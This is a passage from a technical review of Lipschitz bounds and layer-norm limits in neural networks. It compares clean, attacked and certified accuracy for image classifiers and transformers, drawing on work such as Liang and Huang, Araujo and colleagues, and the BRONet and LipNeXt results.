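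ReLU causes some of this shrinkage even when every weight matrix is orthogonal. If half the units are off, the squared length of a typical difference between two inputs falls by about half at each activation. After 18 activations, the difference is about 1/512 of its original length. A cap of √2 per layer would let the layers restore the original length but would raise the network's bound from 1 to 512. The *LiST* networks avoid this problem by using orthogonal layers and GroupSort, which may be why caps so close to 1 were enough for them.

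Loose estimates of a convolution's norm make the shrinkage worse. Some earlier methods bound the norm by multiplying the norm of the reshaped kernel by a constant, which Li and colleagues criticise for favouring convolutions with needlessly low norms. For a 3×3 kernel, the constant is 3. If a convolution's true norm is only 1.5 times that of its reshaped kernel, capping the estimate at 1 limits the true norm to 0.5. Eighteen such layers would shrink every signal at least 262,144-fold.

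If all signals shrank equally, multiplying the output scores would undo the shrinkage, apart from its effect on biases. Unequal shrinkage is harder to undo. If each layer preserves one feature and multiplies another by 0.8, the second is about 55 times weaker than the first after 18 layers. Multiplying the scores magnifies both equally, so the layers themselves have to change, either by raising their smaller singular values or by moving the second feature into a direction that later layers preserve.

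### How the cost depends on the data

The calibrated limit found by *LiST* was about 34.7 on CIFAR-10, 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training on fewer CIFAR-10 images lowered it to 27.1 with 25,000 images, 12.9 with 5,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. With few images, a loosely limited network soon fits the training set and becomes overconfident, so the algorithm tightens the limit. Béthune and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied τ. The network needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy at high values, while at low values the gap was small but accuracy levelled off early. A limit tuned on a small sample may therefore be too tight for the full dataset.

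The drop in clean accuracy can also vary greatly between datasets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises pairs of training inputs whose outputs differ by more than a chosen Lipschitz limit allows. With the limit fixed at 0.032, making the penalty 100 times as strong lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on handwritten digits, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs of ten kinds of object. The method measures the network's outputs and does not cap its layers, so the loose product bound cannot have caused these drops. The strong penalty may still have lowered accuracy by outweighing the classification loss. Even with stronger penalties, some sampled pairs continued to violate the limit.

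### Transformers with caps of 1 and 16

The gap between a low bound and good accuracy is widest in the language models of Newhouse and colleagues. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. They capped every weight matrix except the embeddings at the same RMS-to-RMS norm, which is the spectral norm adjusted for the layer's shape. The baseline was a highly tuned model with the usual normalisation layers and no bound.

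| Cap | Enforcement | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

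With a cap of 1, the model's loss was 5.05, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 156 tokens. The baseline's loss was 3.28, equivalent to about 27 tokens. The model with a cap of 16 matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless for certification, because a guarantee against an input change of 0.1 would require a margin of about 10²⁶³.

The score scale may explain part of the accuracy loss at a cap of 1. The bound of 10 includes a multiplier of 8 on the final scores, and the bound grows only in proportion to that multiplier. Newhouse and colleagues report only one multiplier for this cap, so their table does not separate the effect of the layer norms from that of the scale.

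Depth accounts for much of the growth in the bound. In a feed-forward block with both matrices at the cap of 16, the bound is 16 × 16 divided by 1.13 for the rescaled activation, or about 227. Twelve such blocks, a typical number for a model of this size, would together give a bound of only about 10²⁸. Most of the remaining 236 orders of magnitude presumably come from attention, which multiplies parts of its input by one another. Its bound therefore grows with the largest activations the earlier layers could theoretically produce, and that maximum grows from layer to layer.

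A small model combined a low bound with good performance. A three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

For deep transformers, these results suggest that a designer who uses one shared cap and the standard way of computing the bound has to give up either a meaningful bound or competitive accuracy. However, the two models with a cap of 8 suggest that some layers probably did not need a norm that high. Spectral normalisation holds every layer's norm at the cap, while the soft cap, which mainly reduces the largest singular values, lets norms stay below it. The model with the soft cap was just as accurate, and its bound was 10²⁴ times smaller. Lower limits for some layers would still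 not make the bound useful. If all the factors in a bound of 10²⁶⁴ were equal and half of them could fall to 1, the bound would still be 10¹³².

The model's true sensitivity is unknown. In the model with a cap of 16, the largest activation measured over 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the bound's worst case. But small activations on ordinary text do not rule out a steep slope elsewhere, so the true Lipschitz constant could be modest or very large. It is also unclear whether accurate language models need high sensitivity, since a model with a true constant of 10 might need layers with norms well above 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training. The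 experiments support that use, since the same architecture diverged during training without weight caps.

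## Whether smaller layer norms make a network harder to attack

Limiting layer norms alone does not reliably make a network harder to attack. Limits have helped more when researchers applied them to every part of the network or combined them with adversarial training. The margin certificate, by contrast, requires a small bound on the network's Lipschitz constant no matter how well the network resists attacks.

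### Large norms without large sensitivity

The main argument against norm limits comes from Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*. They describe the usual reasoning in three steps: large layer norms give the network a large Lipschitz constant, a large constant makes the output steep near the images, and a steep output lets a small perturbation change the prediction. They reject the first two steps.

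They counter the first by proving that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and a Lipschitz constant of zero. The proof uses diagonal weight matrices in which two neighbouring layers have no nonzero position in common. For example, diag(1000, 0) sets the second coordinate to zero and diag(0, 1000) then does the same to the first, so the output is zero for every input. This network is useless as a classifier, but every ReLU network, including a useful one, has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large product bound, so a useful network's bound can also be far larger than its Lipschitz constant.

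The second proposition is about networks whose actual Lipschitz constant is large. It assumes that any two images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, so balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. Liang and Huang number the classes and consider a function that equals the class number throughout each ball. This function is continuous on the balls, so a large enough network can match it there to within 0.1. The network has a single output and predicts the class with the nearest number, so an error of 0.1 doesn't change the prediction, and the network classifies every image correctly under every perturbation up to ε.

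The same network can also be made as steep as one likes where there are no images, without changing its predictions on real ones. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the proof, the network must output about −1.1 on a block of inputs with values between 2 and 3, and about 0.1 on another block that starts just above 3. Even with errors of 0.1 at both ends, the output must rise by at least 1 across the gap. For a single input and a gap of 0.001, the slope is at least 1,000, and a narrower gap makes it steeper.

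Both proofs are sound, but they show only that some networks with large norms are robust, not what ordinary training produces. Robustness also doesn't require a large Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues proved that, for any set of separated points, some function with a single small Lipschitz constant can be certified as robust at all of them.

Liang and Huang also argue that a small Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy. Their example is 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches −4, too steep for any 1-Lipschitz function to fit well. Like the sine test of Gouk and colleagues, this example matters much less for a classifier, which only has to rank the classes correctly.

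### Clipping singular values on CIFAR-10

Liang and Huang then tested norm limits on four image classifiers: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. One of their methods clipped the singular values of the convolutions at a fixed level. They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at ε = 1/255, which allowed each colour value in the image to change by up to one of its 255 steps. At 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy was close to zero with every norm-limiting method they tried.

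The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | No clipping | Clipped at 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 55.1% |
| ResNet | 37.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 44.1% |
| SENet | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| RegNet | 34.8% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

Clipping lowered accuracy under attack in 15 of the 20 cases. VGG and RegNet did worse at every clipping level, while ResNet did better at four of the five. Liang and Huang conclude that norm limits are ineffective as a defence and can slightly reduce robustness. The table supports the claim of ineffectiveness better than the claim of reduced robustness. They also observe that robustness falls most under the strongest limits. This holds for limits down to 0.5, but at 0.1 ResNet had its best result and VGG recovered more than six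 points.

Some of the variation may be chance. Very weak weight decay (a strength of 0.00001) raised ResNet's accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 40.9%, but a strength of 0.0001 lowered it to 33.9%. Such erratic changes are unlikely to reflect the size of the weights, so a difference of three or four points between two networks means little. VGG's larger losses, RegNet's losses and ResNet's best gains are all bigger than that.

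Clipping between 0.5 and 2, however, raised clean accuracy in every network except VGG. Stronger weight decay had a more consistent effect. At a strength of 0.01, it raised clean accuracy in all four networks and lowered attacked accuracy in each by between 4 and 12 points. Liang and Huang suggest, but did not test, that limiting the weights leaves training with fewer ways to make the function flat near the images, so training maintains clean accuracy by making the function less flat. They do not consider the conflict between clean and attacked accuracy unavoidable, because earlier work found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie much further apart than typical attacks can move them.

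### The missing limit on batch normalisation

The clipping test did not limit the norms of the batch normalisation layers. Liang and Huang found that these norms grew very large in some of their networks, apparently to compensate for the smaller weights elsewhere. Clipping the convolutions may therefore have done little to make the whole network less sensitive. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same problem in a ResNet-18, where clipping gave little protection until they also removed batch normalisation.

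In a follow-up test, Liang and Huang capped each batch-normalisation layer at 5 and used norm decay, a penalty on the other layers' norms, instead of clipping. The penalty is based on a layer's largest sum of absolute weights in any row or, in a second version, any column. With the column version at the three weakest strengths, ResNet's accuracy under attack stayed between 35.9% and 38.0%, about where it had started. VGG's best result was 64.9%, nearly five points above the unlimited network. With the strongest penalty, three of the four networks did no better than guessing.

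This strengthens the sceptical case, but a cap of 5 is loose, since eight such layers in a row could still magnify a signal 390,625-fold. The training loss was also ordinary cross-entropy, which does little to widen margins. The experiments are good evidence that limiting the convolutions alone is a poor defence, but much weaker evidence about limits that cover every layer. In the *LiST* networks, which had such limits, tightening the network's limit raised accuracy under attack by up to 19 points before the limit became too tight.

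### The norms of adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks provide the strongest evidence that robustness does not require small norms. Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three versions of adversarial training and attacked them at ε = 8/255, which left their other networks with almost no accuracy. The robust networks had layer norms as large as those of ordinary networks or larger. The difference was especially clear for ResNet and SENet.

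The comparison uses the largest row sum as each layer's norm. This is the natural choice for an attack that limits the change to each colour value separately, but it can differ greatly from the spectral norm. For a 100-by-100 matrix, the spectral norm can be between one tenth and ten times the largest row sum. The comparison also leaves out the margins. If adversarial training doubles a network's Lipschitz constant but triples its margins, the network can become more robust even though its norms have grown.

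The result therefore shows that a network can be robust without small norms. It does not show whether smaller norms would have made these networks harder or easier to attack. Testing that requires adding a norm limit to adversarial training while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Adversarial training with a norm penalty

Such an experiment appears in Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*. Along with a term for ordinary weight size, they add to the adversarial loss

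λ · (log B₁ + log B₂ + … + log Bₙ),

where Bᵢ is a fast estimate of the layer's spectral norm, based on a theoretical upper bound. The sum is the logarithm of the product bound, so this is a penalty on the whole network. It includes batch normalisation and omits only the last fully connected layer.

The experiments used a wide residual network on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255 in each colour value. The table compares the results with and without the penalty. PGD is projected gradient descent with a limit on the change to each colour value, and C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

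| Dataset | Test | Adversarial training | With norm penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 86.4% | 80.8% | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 42.6% | 45.7% | +3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, ε = 0.6 | 47.7% | 54.7% | +7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, ε = 0.8 | 33.4% | 43.8% | +10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 59.1% | 55.2% | −3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 19.9% | 21.5% | +1.6 |
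| CIFAR-100 | C&W, ε = 0.6 | 26.3% | 29.4% | +3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W, ε = 0.8 | 18.3% | 22.6% | +4.3 |
| ImageNet | Clean | 50.9% | 51.9% | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | PGD, ε = 0.031 | 11.8% | 12.3% | +0.5 |
| ImageNet | C&W, ε = 1 | 30.7% | 33.8% | +3.1 |
| ImageNet | C&W, ε = 3 | 9.9% | 12.9% | +3.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy under every attack. On each dataset the gains were larger against the Euclidean attack, probably because the spectral norm measures Euclidean stretching and adversarial training had prepared the networks only for the other kind of attack. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by four to six points on the CIFAR datasets but raised it slightly on ImageNet.

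Liang and Huang question whether limiting layer norms changes how steep a network is near the data. Araujo and colleagues also measured this steepness in the CIFAR-10 networks, at the test images. The penalty on layer norms shifted the slopes and made them more concentrated, and the effect was stronger in combination with adversarial training.

Araujo and colleagues ran CIFAR attacks that were thorough for their type, with up to 200 steps and, for PGD, ten restarts, but they did not use AutoAttack, which might have found more adversarial examples. Their accuracy tables also include no network trained with the penalty alone, so they show only what norm control adds to adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding a shared cap to adversarial training. Neither experiment compared using the same limit for every layer with using different limits.

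A penalty may help more if it follows the network's function more closely than the layer norms do. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) penalises the path norm of networks with one hidden layer. This norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adds the products. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units, with incoming weights of 10 and 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and 10. Its path norm is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The corresponding product bound multiplies the largest incoming weight by the sum of the outgoing weights, which gives 10 × 10.1 = 101.

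Latorre and colleagues prove that the path norm bounds the Lipschitz constant when the attacker can change every input value by up to ε, and that it never exceeds the product bound. They report that using the path norm gives a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than limiting each layer. Their method covers only shallow networks, so the question remains open for modern classifiers.

### Two small networks with the same clean accuracy

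Comparisons between networks with and without norm limits are hard to interpret when clean accuracy also differs. Newhouse and colleagues avoided this by choosing two small CIFAR-10 networks that both had about 45% clean accuracy. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 in the RMS-to-RMS norm (about 0.87 in Euclidean terms), and the other had a bound of 7,618.8 (about 435).

When both networks were attacked on 2,000 test images with Euclidean perturbations of increasing size, the accuracy of the network with the smaller bound fell more gradually, and fooling it took larger perturbations. On unaltered images, this network gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but that probability also declined more slowly under attack.

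The difference arose because training gave the first network a function with larger margins relative to its slopes. Its smaller bound alone cannot explain the difference, since dividing the second network's last-layer weights by about 500 would have given that network the same bound without changing any prediction.

The norm limit may have caused this, but the optimisers also differed. Newhouse and colleagues trained the first network with Muon and a soft cap on its singular values, and the second with AdamW and weight decay. The experiment is suggestive at best, because it compared only one pair of networks, at 45% accuracy.

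### Resisting attacks and proving robustness

Norm limits would still matter for certified accuracy even if they did not improve accuracy under attack. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are small too.

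Suppose an adversarially trained network has a margin of 10 and a product bound of 10¹⁰. Its certified radius is then 10/(√2 × 10¹⁰), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if every attack smaller than 0.5 fails.

Other ways to prove robustness don't need a small product bound, but they have drawbacks. Formal verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbations as a set of constraints and searches for a counterexample. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and faster versions sometimes return "unknown". Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but it is slow and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

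The two kinds of robustness are easy to compare wrongly, as in Liang and Huang's objection to orthogonal layers. They ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues built from orthogonal convolutions and measured 8.4% accuracy at ε = 8/255, when the best adversarially trained networks reached 59.5%. But a change of 8/255 in each of an image's 3,072 values can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 at which researchers usually certify such networks. The network's failure under this attack is therefore consistent with a certificate for much smaller perturbations.

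Liang and Huang have a better objection to the favourable results for such networks. These networks usually differ from ordinary ones in activation or architecture as well as in norms, so any gain may come from those other differences. Huang and colleagues' measurements support this concern, since switching from ReLU to MaxMin had a large effect on certified accuracy.

### Certified records in 2025 and 2026

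BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026) have the highest certified accuracies among networks with layers fixed at norm 1. BRONet builds its convolutions from reflections, which preserve length. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around padding preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

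The table gives the results Hu and colleagues report for both. ε is measured in the Euclidean norm throughout. "Generated images" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
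| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | Yes | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | No | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

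On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is within a point of the 93.2% that Liang and Huang's ordinary ResNet-18 reached, although LipNeXt had 512 million parameters and was trained with generated images. A norm of 1 in every layer therefore need not reduce clean accuracy much on this dataset. On ImageNet, the two LipNeXt results come from separate networks trained for different perturbation sizes, and training for the larger size lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

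Size accounts for part of LipNeXt's lead. Its ImageNet networks in the table have 2 billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to 64, but going to 128 gave no further gain.

Networks that fix every layer at norm 1 have been only slightly more accurate than those that penalise the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. LiResNet takes the second approach, estimating the Lipschitz constant of each block and penalising their product. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, it had 81.0% clean accuracy and 69.8% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet, which fixes every layer at norm 1, had 81.6% and 70.6%. BRONet's lead was larger on ImageNet, with 37.6% certified accuracy to LiResNet's 35.0%, but it also had more parameters.

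The certified figures assume norms of exactly 1, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt because it trains in low precision. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.001, the true bound could be about 3% higher than the assumed one. Hu and colleagues reset their matrices to the nearest orthogonal ones after every pass over the data, which keeps such errors from building up during training.

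### Attacked accuracy in current networks

Brau and colleagues give 74% accuracy under attack as the current record for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They do not state the perturbation size, but the standard test for such records allows a change of 8/255 in each colour value. The record in 2020 was 59.5%. The 74% network trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

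Training on generated images has also raised the certified accuracy of certified networks by as much as eight points. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues report a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set, so further gains of that size soon require very large training sets.

The 74% and LipNeXt's 81.7% are not comparable, because the attacker in the first case can make changes up to twelve times as long, and because 74% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy while 81.7% is a lower bound. *LiST* tested both kinds of network against the same Euclidean attack, and the adversarially trained network scored 20 points higher than a norm-limited network with about the same clean accuracy.
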